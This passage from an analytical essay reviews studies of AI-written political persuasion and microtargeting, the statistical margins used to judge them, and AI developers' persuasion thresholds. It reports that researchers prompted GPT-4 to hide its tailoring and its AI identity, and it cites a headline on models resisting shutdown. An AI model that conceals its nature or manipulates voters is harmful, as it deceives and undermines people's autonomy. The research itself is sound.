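| Share left on election day | 38% | 38% | Follow-up after five weeks |
| Share of voters reached | 20% | 50% | Assumption |
| Share left after the other side replies | 50% | 100% | Assumption |
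| Voters who switch, per million | 160 | 3,420 | Product of the rows above |
| Change in the winning margin, per million | 320 | 6,840 | Twice the number who switch |

For the middle case, the calculation is 6 × 0.5 × 0.14 × 0.38 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.016 percentage points of the electorate, or 160 voters in a million. The winning margin changes by twice that, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

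The step from agreement to votes is the weakest. Ads in the 2016 experiments moved candidate ratings by about 1.2 points and votes by an estimated 0.7. This suggests a ratio near 0.6, but the true effect on votes could have been zero. The ratio could be much lower for a policy message, since a voter can change their mind about privacy law and still vote for the same party.

The next two rows use figures from Chen and colleagues. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what percentage of an ad's effect in a survey would remain if it ran as a YouTube ad that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Applying these estimates to AI messages is a further assumption. In the team's first experiment, persuasion raised support for a policy on college tuition by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later, so 38%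 of the effect remained.

Chen and colleagues do a simpler calculation. They multiply the 5 points that lasted by the lowest expert guess, 1%, to get 0.05 points, or 21,000 votes among 42 million viewers of a month-long ad campaign. This treats a change in policy support as a change in vote. The median guess of 14% would give 294,000 votes, so the choice of guess matters far more here than any sampling error in the experiment.

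The chain can also be used in reverse, to find the shift in agreement needed to tie a race. If the winning margin is half a percentage point, 0.25% of voters would have to switch. In the high case, that takes a shift of 4.4 points. In the middle case it takes 94 points, which is practically impossible on a 100-point scale. Someone could defend either figure as the smallest effect of interest for the same election.

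Some races are much closer than that. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. In an electorate of that size, even the middle case would change the margin by about 1,900 votes. Any effect above zero could decide a close enough race, so no threshold can identify effects that are too small to change the result of any election. A useful threshold has to be based on how often an effect of a given size would change a result, or be set for a particular kind of race.

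The calculation also assumes that a campaign reaches voters at random. A campaign that concentrates on undecided voters in marginal districts could do much better, as the canvassing group did.

### A share of what a plain message achieves

Evaluating claims about tailoring doesn't require most of these assumptions. Suppose a campaign already has generic AI messages and wants to know whether adding personal data is worthwhile. If both kinds of message reach the same people and their effects fade at the same rate, the other steps in the chain cancel out, leaving the ratio of the tailoring advantage to the generic effect.

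In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, the generic GPT-4 message had an average effect of 6.20 points. A 10% improvement would add 0.62 points, and a 25% improvement would add 1.55. Either gain could be worthwhile for a campaign that sends millions of messages and already has the data to tailor them, because each tailored message costs little extra.

A relative margin also has problems. The generic message's effect ranged from 1.07 points on renewable energy to 11.94 on sanctions against China, so a 25% margin would range from 0.3 to 3.0 points. Where the generic message has little effect, the margin is too small for any realistic experiment to test. The baseline is also an estimate, so its uncertainty carries over to the margin. A large proportional gain on a tiny effect may still be harmless, so a relative margin is better suited to judging whether a technique is useful to a persuader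 than how much damage it could do.

### The same interval under different margins

In the invented trial with 1,000 people per group, tailoring added 1 point, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 2.8. Whether this trial is reassuring depends on the margin:

| Smallest effect of interest | Size | Does the trial exclude it? | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the generic message's effect | 0.6 points | No | 21,500 |
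| Average effect of one 2016 ad on ratings | 1.2 points | No | 5,400 |
| 25% of the generic message's effect | 1.5 points | No | 3,400 |
| Half of the generic message's effect | 3.0 points | Yes | 860 |
| Enough to swing a half-point race, high case | 4.4 points | Yes | 400 |

The last column gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance that the upper bound falls below the margin if tailoring adds nothing. The formula is n = 2 × (2.49 × SD / margin)², where 2.49 is 1.645 + 0.84 and SD, the standard deviation, is 25 points as before.

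So a reader who worries about AI swinging elections could take this trial as good news, while a reader who wants to know whether campaigns should bother with tailoring would learn little from it. They can agree about the data and still disagree about what "no meaningful advantage" means. Experiments rarely settle whether tailoring is worth the effort because, as the table shows, ruling out a 10% improvement takes more than fifty times as many people as ruling out a decisive one.

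### Are the margins arbitrary?

Margins are somewhat arbitrary, and a researcher who sees the confidence interval first can choose a margin that gives the conclusion they want. If the interval's upper bound is 2.8 points, someone who wants to reassure the public could set the margin at 3 points and conclude that any effect is too small to matter, while a critic could set it at 2.5 and conclude that the study hasn't ruled out an effect that matters.

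In the advertising study, Coppock and colleagues compared general election ads with primary ads and found a difference in effect of about 0.12 points on the five-point rating scale, with an upper limit of about 0.25. They concluded that any difference between the two phases is "not of large political importance". That may be right, but 0.25 points is five times the average effect of an ad, so the two phases could still differ by much more than an ad normally achieves.

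Preregistration, where researchers publish their plans before collecting data, prevents them from changing the margin afterwards, but only if the plan states one. One of Hackenburg and Margetts' preregistered questions was whether tailored messages are more persuasive than untailored ones, which doesn't specify how much more persuasive they would have to be to matter. A preregistered margin can also be too large. If a team chose 10 points, almost any tailoring experiment would rule out an effect that large.

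Researchers can also report their conclusions under several margins. The choice of margin makes no difference if every defensible one leads to the same conclusion. If the conclusions differ, as they do in the table above, readers at least know that their disagreement is about elections or campaign budgets, not the experiment.

The simplest option is to report the upper bound and let readers compare it with the margin they think matters. A statement such as "The data exclude advantages above 2.8 points" is true whatever margin a reader chooses. Every paper should include one, but a company deciding whether to release a model still needs a cut-off. Without a chosen cut-off, people usually fall back on testing whether the advantage differs from zero. That test would flag a trivial 0.1-point advantage in a huge study and miss a possible 6-point advantage in a small one, so it is hard to defend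 as less arbitrary than choosing a cut-off.

### What AI developers use as thresholds

AI companies have had to decide how much persuasive power is too much, so their safety frameworks are an obvious place to look for a margin. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) treated persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It had four levels:

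| Level | What the model's content can match or do |
|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article |
| Medium | Typical human content, such as a reputable op-ed or a chat with a random person |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, so the threshold between medium and high determined whether a model could be released. No experiment could establish where that threshold lay, because OpenAI gave no effect size for the country-wide change agent it used as a benchmark and no way to recruit such people for a comparison group. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

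The medium level is easier to test because researchers can compare AI messages with ordinary human ones. On OpenAI's scale, a model found to be as persuasive as a typical person belongs at medium, not low. OpenAI expected such a model to significantly aid biased journalism and typical scams, much like hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce. When OpenAI rated its o1 model as medium, it relied mainly on how persuasive raters thought the messages were. Chen and colleagues object that such ratings rarely track real changes in attitude.

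In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that OpenAI already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI also restricted the framework to severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To qualify, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria but did not specify which ones it failed. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added that the company would rely on restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and on investigating misuse.

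None of these reasons is a finding that AI persuasion is weak, so the removal is not evidence of a small effect. Critics thought the removal was a mistake. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a research category, its label for risks that needed more study before it could track them.

OpenAI later brought manipulation back, including influence operations and election interference, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with European Union and Californian rules. But OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and sets no levels for it, although it does for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It argues that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

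In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the capabilities that can trigger extra safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The company told Axios that it had developed new evaluations, including some with human participants. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, still lists harmful manipulation among the misuse risks.

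Neither OpenAI's levels nor Google's definition includes an effect size in percentage points that an experiment could rule out. Google's definition uses the word "substantially" without a number, so a 6-point shift in agreement might or might not qualify.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating some models as having crossed a capability threshold because OpenAI could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. The same rule would suit persuasion experiments well. OpenAI would compare the upper confidence bound on the persuasive effect with the threshold, and treat the model as having crossed it whenever the bound is higher. A non-significant result from a small study would then be a reason for caution. To apply the rule, OpenAI would first have to specify how large an effect, in points, crosses the threshold.

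## Did the best-known microtargeting study show that personal data add nothing?

Hackenburg and Margetts did not show that personal data add nothing, but their evidence for that is stronger than the phrase "not significant" suggests. On average, GPT-4's tailored messages were slightly less persuasive than its generic ones, and the results rule out an average benefit from tailoring of more than about 1 point across the four issues. They don't rule out a benefit several times larger on a particular issue. GPT-4 wrote all the messages in July 2023, so the experiment also can't show how well later models would use the same personal data.

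### Four groups and two prompts

The analysis covers 8,587 American adults from Prolific, a sample that leaned liberal and Democratic. Participants first reported ten attributes: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. Hackenburg and Margetts chose these partly because campaigns can find them in voter databases. Software then randomly assigned each person to one of four groups and one of four issues: digital privacy, sanctions against China, support for NATO or renewable energy.

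| Group | Probability | People | What GPT-4 received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | .10 | 860 | Nothing (no message) |
| Generic | .16 | 1,370 | The issue stance only |
| Accurate targeting | .64 | 5,500 | The stance and 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 of the reader's attributes |
| False targeting | .10 | 860 | The stance and 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 wrong attributes |

The prompt for the generic message described GPT-4 as a political persuasion expert and requested about 200 words that would persuade "a person" to agree with the stance. In the paper, this is the "best message" condition, though the message was just what GPT-4 wrote without any information about the reader.

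For a tailored message, the prompt described GPT-4 as an expert in microtargeting, listed the attributes of "person X" and asked for an argument that would persuade that person. It instructed GPT-4 to choose arguments, tone and style to suit the attributes but never mention them, so that readers would not notice the tailoring. Both prompts also instructed GPT-4 not to reveal that it was an AI.

The two prompts therefore differ in more than the data. The tailored prompt also assigned a different role and added a restriction, either of which could have helped or hurt. For a campaign deciding whether to connect its voter database at all, the relevant comparison is between accurate targeting and the generic message. Comparing accurate with false targeting comes closer to isolating the value of the data, because the prompts for those two groups differed only in the personal details supplied.

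After reading, participants answered five questions about the issue. About 412 people, or 4%, left before answering. Hackenburg and Margetts report a sensitivity analysis showing that uneven dropout could not have produced their results. They also adjusted for party, ideology and political knowledge. This adjustment was not in their preregistered plan, but it did not change the overall results.

### The average effect of tailoring

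The table shows each message's effect against the control group, in points. The last column comes from the published estimates and p-values.

| Issue | Generic | Accurate | False | Accurate minus generic | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 | +1.65 | −0.7 to 4.0 |
| China sanctions | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 | −4.65 | −7.4 to −1.9 |
| NATO support | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 | −2.75 | −5.4 to −0.1 |
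| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 | −0.66 | −2.8 to 1.5 |
| Average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 | −1.37 | −3.6 to 0.9 |

The paper reports p = .226 for the average, which corresponds to z = 1.21. Dividing the difference of 1.37 by 1.21 gives a standard error of 1.13, and −1.37 ± 1.96 × 1.13 gives the interval. For China, the paper reports only p < .001, so the interval shown is the widest that p-value allows. The averages give more weight to issues with more precise estimates.

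With a standard error of 1.13, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 1.13, or about 3.2 points. That is half the effect of the generic message, and few people would expect ten facts from a voter file to make a message 50% more persuasive. Before the data came in, someone could fairly have objected that the experiment would probably miss any realistic benefit.

The objection is weaker now because the estimate came out below zero. The 95% interval ends at 0.9 points and the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.5, so both exclude a 25% gain over the generic message (1.55 points). A 10% gain (0.62 points) is above the one-sided bound but inside the 95% interval. If the two kinds of message had tied exactly, the upper bound would have been 1.9 points, and a 25% gain would have remained possible. The result is strong partly because of where the estimate happened to fall, but it is still a strong result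 about the average for this model, prompt and set of issues.

### Correct data against wrong data

If personal data added nothing, messages tailored to the wrong attributes should do as well as those tailored to the right ones. On average, accurate targeting did better by 1.71 points (p = .152). The same steps give a standard error of 1.19 and an interval of about −0.6 to 4.1, so correct data could have added nothing or as much as 4 points, which is two-thirds of the generic message's effect.

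On NATO, the accuracy of the personal data clearly mattered. Accurately targeted messages moved readers by 5.62 points and falsely targeted ones by 0.96 (p < .001). But the generic message moved them more than either, by 8.37 points. Across all four issues, the generic message moved readers 3.08 points more than falsely targeted messages did (p = .016, interval 0.6 to 5.6).

One explanation is that GPT-4 made some use of the data, but tailoring weakened its arguments more than it strengthened them. An argument written for a particular sort of person may leave out points that would convince nearly everyone. Hackenburg and Margetts similarly suggest that the most persuasive argument may depend more on the issue than on the audience. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what the groups believe, or reduced them to stereotypes. They note that training on human feedback can push a model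 towards one typical view per group, as if all Democrats thought alike.

Alternatively, inaccurate personal data may make messages less persuasive even if accurate data don't help. A message meant for a 61-year-old religious conservative could well put off a 28-year-old secular liberal, and accurate targeting would then look effective only by comparison. To separate these explanations, the experiment would have needed another group whose messages were written using the microtargeting prompt but no personal attributes.

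### Why the published p-values may be too large

The p-value for the average doesn't fit the results for the separate issues. With about 5,500 people in one group and 1,370 in the other, a standard error of 1.13 would require individual answers to have a standard deviation of about 37 points, but the issue-level p-values imply about 18 to 23. A standard deviation of 21 would give a standard error of about 0.6 and a 95% interval of roughly −2.6 to −0.1. The minimum detectable effect would then be 1.8 points, not 3.2.

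A likely explanation is that the analysis treated the two averages as independent. Both are differences from the same control group, so that group's score cancels out when they are compared, but treating them as independent counts its sampling error twice. Recalculating under the assumption of independence, with approximate group sizes, gives p-values of .24, .17 and .02 for the three comparisons between kinds of message, compared with the published values of .23, .15 and .02.

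With the smaller standard errors, two non-significant results become barely significant. Tailored messages would be slightly worse than generic ones, and correct data would be better than wrong data, with an interval of about 0.2 to 3.2 points. These figures are approximate and both intervals have a limit close to zero, so claiming either effect would require checking the individual answers, which Hackenburg and Margetts have published. Either way, the case against a large average benefit from tailoring gets stronger, because the upper limit for that benefit falls from 0.9 points to about zero.

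### Does more data help?

The accurate targeting group contained five subgroups of about 1,100 people, whose messages used one, three, five, seven or nine attributes. Each extra attribute was associated with a gain of 0.13 points (standard error 0.10, interval −0.07 to 0.33, p = .20). Going from one attribute to nine adds eight, so the estimated gain is 1.0 point, with an interval of about −0.6 to 2.6.

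A gain of 2.6 points from fuller data would matter to a campaign, but it is a gain over a message that used a single attribute, not over the generic message. The average tailored message used five attributes and had an effect of 4.83 points. At the steepest slope in the interval, four more attributes would add 1.3 points, for a total of about 6.1, still slightly below the generic message's 6.2. More data of the same kind would probably not have put tailoring ahead, unless chance had also lowered the tailored average or raised the generic one.

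Estimating a slope means assuming that every attribute adds the same amount. Hackenburg and Margetts also compared the subgroups without that assumption and found no significant difference between one attribute and nine (p = .805). The results varied by issue. On digital privacy, the slope was 0.35 points per attribute (p = .066), which is compatible with a gain of up to 5.8 points from the first attribute to the ninth. On NATO, the estimate was negative.

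No single attribute stood out either. An overall test of whether all ten were equally useful for tailoring gave p = .689, which doesn't rule out moderate differences between them. Hackenburg and Margetts also point out that combinations might matter, such as tailoring to age and gender together. In a longer version of the abstract, they write that their results hold "even when manipulating the type and number of attributes". No variation produced a significant benefit, but the intervals for these follow-up questions leave much more room for one than the interval for the average does.

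### What might happen on a fifth issue

The effect of tailoring also varied widely by issue, which the average does not show. Tailoring lowered persuasion by 4.65 points on China and raised it by an estimated 1.65 points on digital privacy. Sampling error alone would rarely produce differences this large (a standard test for heterogeneity, using the recalculated standard errors, gives p of about .004). The largest earlier evaluation of microtargeting, by Ben Tappin and colleagues, had also found a benefit that depended on the issue, as Hackenburg and Margetts note.

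A rough prediction interval for a new issue takes three steps:

1. The plain average of the four differences is −1.6 points, and their standard deviation is 2.7. Dividing by √4 gives the average a standard error of 1.4.
2. The variance of the four differences is 7.4, of which sampling error accounts for about 1.6. That leaves 5.7 for real variation, so τ is about 2.4.
3. The interval is −1.6 ± 1.96 × √(2.4² + 1.4²), or about −7 to 4 points.

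Even this interval is too narrow, because four issues give a very poor estimate of τ. Replacing 1.96 with 3.18, the multiplier from a t-distribution for four observations, widens it to about −10 to 7. Leaving out China lowers the estimate of τ from 2.4 to 1.8. These numbers are too uncertain to guide a campaign or a regulation, but they show that an average benefit near zero on these issues is weak evidence about the benefit on another issue.

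Tailoring looks most promising on digital privacy, where it may have gained up to 4 points over the generic message. But on that issue, messages based on wrong attributes did just as well as messages based on right ones (8.03 points against 8.02). If tailoring did help, the correct facts may not have been the reason, because the microtargeting prompt could have led GPT-4 to write a better argument whatever facts it contained. Correct facts could still have contributed something, since the group sizes and a standard deviation of 20 suggest an interval of about 3 points either side of zero for the difference between right and wrong data.

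Tailoring may also work differently across audiences. The paper reports in passing that the tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or over more than younger people.

### Did the messages feel tailored?

After giving their opinions, participants said how similar to themselves the person most persuaded by the message would be, on a scale from very different to very similar. Readers of accurately targeted messages were 4.3 percentage points more likely to choose "somewhat similar" than readers of generic messages (p = .001) and 4.4 points more likely than readers of falsely targeted ones (p = .009). Readers of falsely targeted messages were 2.8 points more likely than the accurate group to choose "very different" (p = .001). These figures are differences in the share of people choosing each answer, not points on the agreement scale.

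The differences are real but small. If tailoring worked only on the extra 4.3% who saw a message as suited to someone like them, each of those people would have to move about 23 points to raise the group's average by 1 point. So GPT-4 may have tailored its messages too weakly for the experiment to be a good test of personalization.

But the prompt had told GPT-4 to hide the tailoring, so the weak signs of it are partly by design. A message could also use the right argument for a retired nurse without her feeling that it was written for someone like her. The question measures how readers perceived the fit, and tailoring may be good even when readers don't notice it.

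Readers of accurately targeted messages were also 3 percentage points more likely to think an AI had written them (p = .012). Suspicion of AI could have made those messages less persuasive, but it can't plausibly explain the whole gap with generic messages, because it would have had to reduce the messages' effect on each of the extra 3% of readers by about 46 points.

### The exchange with Teeny and Matz

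Jacob Teeny of Northwestern University and Sandra Matz of Columbia University, who study personalized persuasion, responded to the paper in a letter to the journal. Its title says researchers need to understand "When" and not "If" generative AI can enhance such persuasion. In their reply, Hackenburg and Margetts attribute two main arguments to the letter, one about how strongly GPT-4 tailored the messages and one about the kind of data.

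Teeny and Matz argued first that GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough, and they plotted the data on perceived similarity. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed this was a possible explanation and pointed out that they had reported the same weak evidence themselves.

The two sides disagreed about the data. Teeny and Matz considered the null result "expected" because the experiment used "simple sociodemographics" rather than "rich psychological characteristics". Their own paper, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), covered seven small studies with 1,788 people in all and found that ChatGPT messages matched to readers' psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones.

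Hackenburg and Margetts found this argument puzzling. They replied that decades of political science show that party, race, age and gender strongly shape attitudes, voting and receptiveness to messages. Campaigns can also get these facts, but they rarely have personality scores. Their experiment had measured changes in attitude directly, unlike several of the studies Teeny and Matz cited.

Their point about campaigns is persuasive. If the worry is a party giving a chatbot its voter database, this was a sensible experiment to run, whatever personality data might add. Their point about political science is weaker, because knowing that someone is a Republican helps predict what they think about NATO, but tailoring requires knowing which argument would change their mind. The original paper also makes this distinction. Microtargeting works only if people respond differently to the same message,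 and several of the studies the paper cites suggest that they mostly respond alike.

That doesn't establish that psychological data would do better. Jones and Bergen, who cite both letters, note that studies using psychological data had found benefits and studies using demographic data had not. They consider it premature to attribute this to the type of data, because the studies differed in many other ways. In particular, the two studies they discuss that used psychological data measured how effective people thought a message was, not whether it changed beliefs or behaviour.

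Hackenburg's expectations were more definite in a June 2024 interview, *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024). He and Margetts discussed the browsing histories and personality estimates that consultancies collect. Hackenburg thought such "intimate" data were unlikely to bring significant gains if basic facts brought none, though he added that nobody should take his word for it. By October, the reply to Teeny and Matz allowed that effective microtargeting might need "richer data on intended targets". The experiment supports neither prediction because none of its messages used such data.

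Teeny and Matz have since set out a framework for research on AI and personalization. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an article about that framework, still describes demographic information as possibly too broad to be very useful, and behaviour, values and personality as more promising. It also describes AI as more useful, for now, for choosing who sees an advertisement than for personalizing the message. The critics and the original researchers hold similar views on how much a model gains from a list of demographic facts.

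### What the researchers and the university claimed

The paper's claims vary in strength. Hackenburg and Margetts accurately report in the abstract that the effects of tailored and generic messages were "not statistically different". The heading of the main figure is a stronger claim, that microtargeting "does not enhance the persuasive influence of GPT-4". A reader who saw only that heading could reasonably conclude that the researchers had ruled out any benefit. Hackenburg and Margetts are more cautious in the discussion.

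They write there that they expect their findings to be "a lower bound" for what language models can do with microtargeting, because they tested one model and one way of prompting it. They mean that future models and methods should do at least as well, which is a reasonable forecast, but the experiment doesn't test it. The phrase doesn't refer to the lower end of their confidence interval, which is −3.6 points, a substantial loss.

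Other features of the design may have exaggerated the benefit of tailoring. People read the messages because the researchers paid them to, and the personal facts came from the readers themselves, whereas a voter file may contain mistakes. Hackenburg and Margetts also had GPT-4 hide its identity and the tailoring, partly to capture the largest possible effect. A campaign using the same model and prompt might gain less from tailoring than the experiment suggests, even if it would gain more with a better model.

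The University of Oxford's press release, *Effectiveness of large language models in political microtargeting assessed in new study*, follows the paper's abstract closely and repeats its careful phrase "not statistically different". It leaves out the size of the difference, any measure of uncertainty and the warning that later models might do better. It also omits the results for individual issues, including the two on which tailored messages did significantly worse than generic ones.

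In the release, Hackenburg offers "really two plausible explanations" for the result, either that microtargeting with text is not very effective or that GPT-4 can't do it well when used in this way. Both assume that there was no benefit. A modest benefit on some issues, offset by losses on others, would also fit the data. Margetts's milder comment about the claims of big tech leaders is easier to defend. If those leaders promised that personal data would make messages dramatically more persuasive, an upper limit of about 1 point on the average benefit is good evidence against that promise, at least for GPT-4 and short texts.

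The same holds for the paper's conclusion that this kind of personalization seemed unlikely to cause "a dramatic rise" in the persuasiveness of static political messages. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, a review with Hackenburg among its many co-authors, used this experiment and two others to suggest that tailored political messaging "may be less transformative than has been feared".

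The 2024 experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from personalization. The much larger 2025 chat experiments by Hackenburg, Margetts and colleagues found an average gain of 0.43 points, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.64. The 2024 experiment had only about a 7% chance of detecting a gain that small, given the standard error implied by its published p-value.

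## Why do other studies find that personalization helps?

Most of the studies that found a clear benefit asked people how persuasive they found a message, not what they thought about the issue afterwards. Many also compared messages that suited the reader with messages that suited someone else, although a campaign that didn't personalize would use a good generic message. The best-known study that did measure opinions was a debate experiment with GPT-4. Its researchers corrected the key p-value in September 2026, and the study no longer supports the claim that personal data made the model more persuasive. The most precise estimate comes from the British chat experiments of 2025, in which personalization added less than half a point.

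### Matching messages and clashing ones

The case for using psychological data rests largely on the seven small studies by Matz and colleagues. In the first, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone ads written by GPT-3. One ad in each pair was written for people high in a personality trait, such as extraversion, and the other for people low in it. Participants said which ad they found more effective, then filled in a personality questionnaire.

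For each one standard deviation increase in extraversion, people's preference for the extraverted ad was 0.40 standard deviations stronger on average (interval 0.16 to 0.63). The effects for openness to experience and conscientiousness were 0.36 and 0.29, while agreeableness had no clear effect. When the team repeated the study with 471 people, the effects for extraversion, openness and conscientiousness fell to 0.29, 0.16 and 0.20, as significant results from small studies often do.

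An extravert might prefer the extraverted ad because it appeals to her or because the introverted one puts her off. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that most of their studies can't separate these explanations. The difference matters in the 2024 microtargeting experiment, where GPT-4's messages did better with the right personal data than with the wrong data, but its generic messages did better than both.

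*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also compared matching messages with clashing ones. GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrote real British political ads from Facebook, once for people high in openness and once for people low in it. The study used the ten pairs from each model that differed most, according to software that predicts which personalities a text will attract. For each model, about 800 people rated the persuasiveness of ten ads each on a five-point scale.

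For ChatGPT's ads, each standard deviation of mismatch between the reader's openness and the ad's lowered the rating by 0.03 points (interval 0.02 to 0.04). For GPT-3's ads, the drop was 0.01 (p = .057). The same team found larger drops, of 0.07 and 0.08, in two studies of the original ads. Matching therefore had a weaker effect with the AI-rewritten ads than with the originals, perhaps because the originals also differed in subject.

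### Can a warning cancel the effect?

*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) used real Facebook ads without AI rewriting. The study recruited only people in the top or bottom 30% for openness, which probably makes the effect of matching larger than it would be in the general population. Each participant rated five ads that did not match their personality, five that did, and five that matched but came with a pop-up warning about microtargeting.

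In three experiments with 666, 432 and 669 people, matching ads without a warning scored 0.22, 0.15 and 0.17 points higher than non-matching ads on a five-point scale. All three intervals exclude zero, but two only narrowly. The warning lowered ratings by 0.03, 0.03 and 0.06 points, and only the last drop was significant.

Carrella and colleagues then ran three equivalence tests with a margin of 0.126 points, the default in their software. All three found the warning equivalent to no warning, so they concluded that it had no meaningful effect. But that margin is 59% to 85% of the advantage that the warning was supposed to remove, so a warning could cancel more than half of the advantage and still pass the test.

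The average reduction across the three experiments, with weights calculated from the published intervals, is 0.04 points (interval 0.003 to 0.08), or about a quarter of the average targeting advantage. These numbers fit the claim in the paper's title, that warnings fail to eliminate the advantage, better than the claim that warnings do nothing.

### Ratings, opinions and money

None of these studies asked participants what they thought about a political issue before and after reading. Simchon and colleagues nevertheless estimated, using a simulation, that moving from a typical personality mismatch to a perfect match would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. They counted people as persuaded if their rating of the ad rose above 3, the midpoint of the scale. Someone whose rating goes from 2.9 to 3.1 thinks slightly better of the ad, but may not have changed their mind about anything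 else.

Simchon and colleagues defend using self-reported persuasion by citing a meta-analysis in which it had a correlation of 0.41 with measures of attitudes or intentions. That is a real link, but it leaves over 80% of the variation unexplained. The correlation could also arise without any persuasion, since people who already support a policy tend to like ads for it.

Carrella and colleagues discuss this objection and cite a study of anti-vaping ads, in which the ads people found more persuasive also made them less susceptible to vaping much later. This is better evidence that ratings can identify effective messages, but it doesn't show how many points of opinion change correspond to a 0.2-point rise in a rating.

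Matz and colleagues also asked about donations, which are closer to behaviour. In one study, 196 people read five AI-written speeches for climate action and said how much they would donate to each politician's campaign, up to $100. The speeches appealed to values that liberals or conservatives tend to hold. For each standard deviation that participants were more liberal, they offered about $2 more to the politicians making liberal arguments than to those making conservative ones.

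In a stricter, preregistered study, each of 320 people saw only one climate speech and one iPhone ad. Matching raised the rated effectiveness of the speech by 0.23 standard deviations (interval 0.02 to 0.43), but the effect on intended donations was 0.08 (−0.14 to 0.30). For the iPhone ad, the effects were 0.25 on rated effectiveness and 0.04 on the amount people would pay. The intervals for ratings and money overlap so much that the study can't show matching affects one more than the other. It also can't rule out a useful effect on donations, and nobody in either study gave any money.

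### Tailored ads against generic ads

Only the last study by Matz and colleagues compared tailored messages with generic ones. They invited back 297 people whose personalities they already knew, and ChatGPT wrote each person two ads based on their most extreme trait, one for a weekend in Rome and one for Nike sneakers. Everyone also rated a generic ad for each product.

In a comparison of only the first ad people saw for each product, the tailored Rome ad scored 0.43 points higher than the generic one on a seven-point scale. People who saw the tailored ad were also willing to pay $117 more for the trip, and the paper's standardized interval corresponds to a range of about $5 to $228. For the sneakers, the differences were 0.17 points and $5, and both intervals included zero.

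The study by Matz and colleagues doesn't establish that tailoring worked better for a holiday than for a pair of shoes. The two gains in rated effectiveness differ by only 0.26 points, and a rough test of that difference gives p = .26. Matz and colleagues suggest that a holiday offers more to personalize, which may be true.

The generic ads were also a weak baseline. Their prompt requested only a short ad, whereas the generic prompt in the 2024 political experiment instructed GPT-4 to write as a persuasion expert. In the examples that Matz and colleagues print, the generic Rome ad is shorter than the tailored ones and ends in hashtags. Some readers may have preferred the tailored ads for reasons unrelated to their personality.

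### The GPT-4 debates

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured opinions directly. They assigned 900 Americans to short online debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly chosen side against another participant or GPT-4 in three timed rounds. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

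Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Salvi and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of opponent changed the odds of a participant ending up closer to the opponent's side. The baseline was a human opponent who had no personal data about the participant.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | < .01 |
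| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | .30 |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | .38 |

GPT-4's advantage over people was significant with personal data (first row) but not without it (second row). That doesn't show that the two rows differ, or that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive. Comparing the rows directly gives 1.812/1.219 ≈ 1.49, or about 49% higher odds with personal data.

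The original article reported p = .04 for the comparison between personalized and ordinary GPT-4, and concluded that the personalized version strongly outperformed the ordinary one. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) attributed that p-value to a calculation error and corrected it to .07, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. They now write that this comparison alone cannot conclusively establish that personalization adds anything.

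By then, Carrella and colleagues had repeated the stronger claim. Citing an earlier version of the study, they wrote that GPT-4's advantage "dropped significantly" without personal information.

The corrected result is inconclusive, because the interval includes both no benefit from personal data and a benefit that more than doubles the odds. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4. The interval implies a standard error of 0.217 on the logarithmic scale, so the minimum detectable effect is an increase in the odds of about 84%. That is about as large as personalized GPT-4's whole lead over human debaters.

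Salvi and colleagues also calculate from their main result that when personalized GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. The same calculation comparing GPT-4 with personal data to GPT-4 without it gives 60%, with an interval from 49% to 69%.

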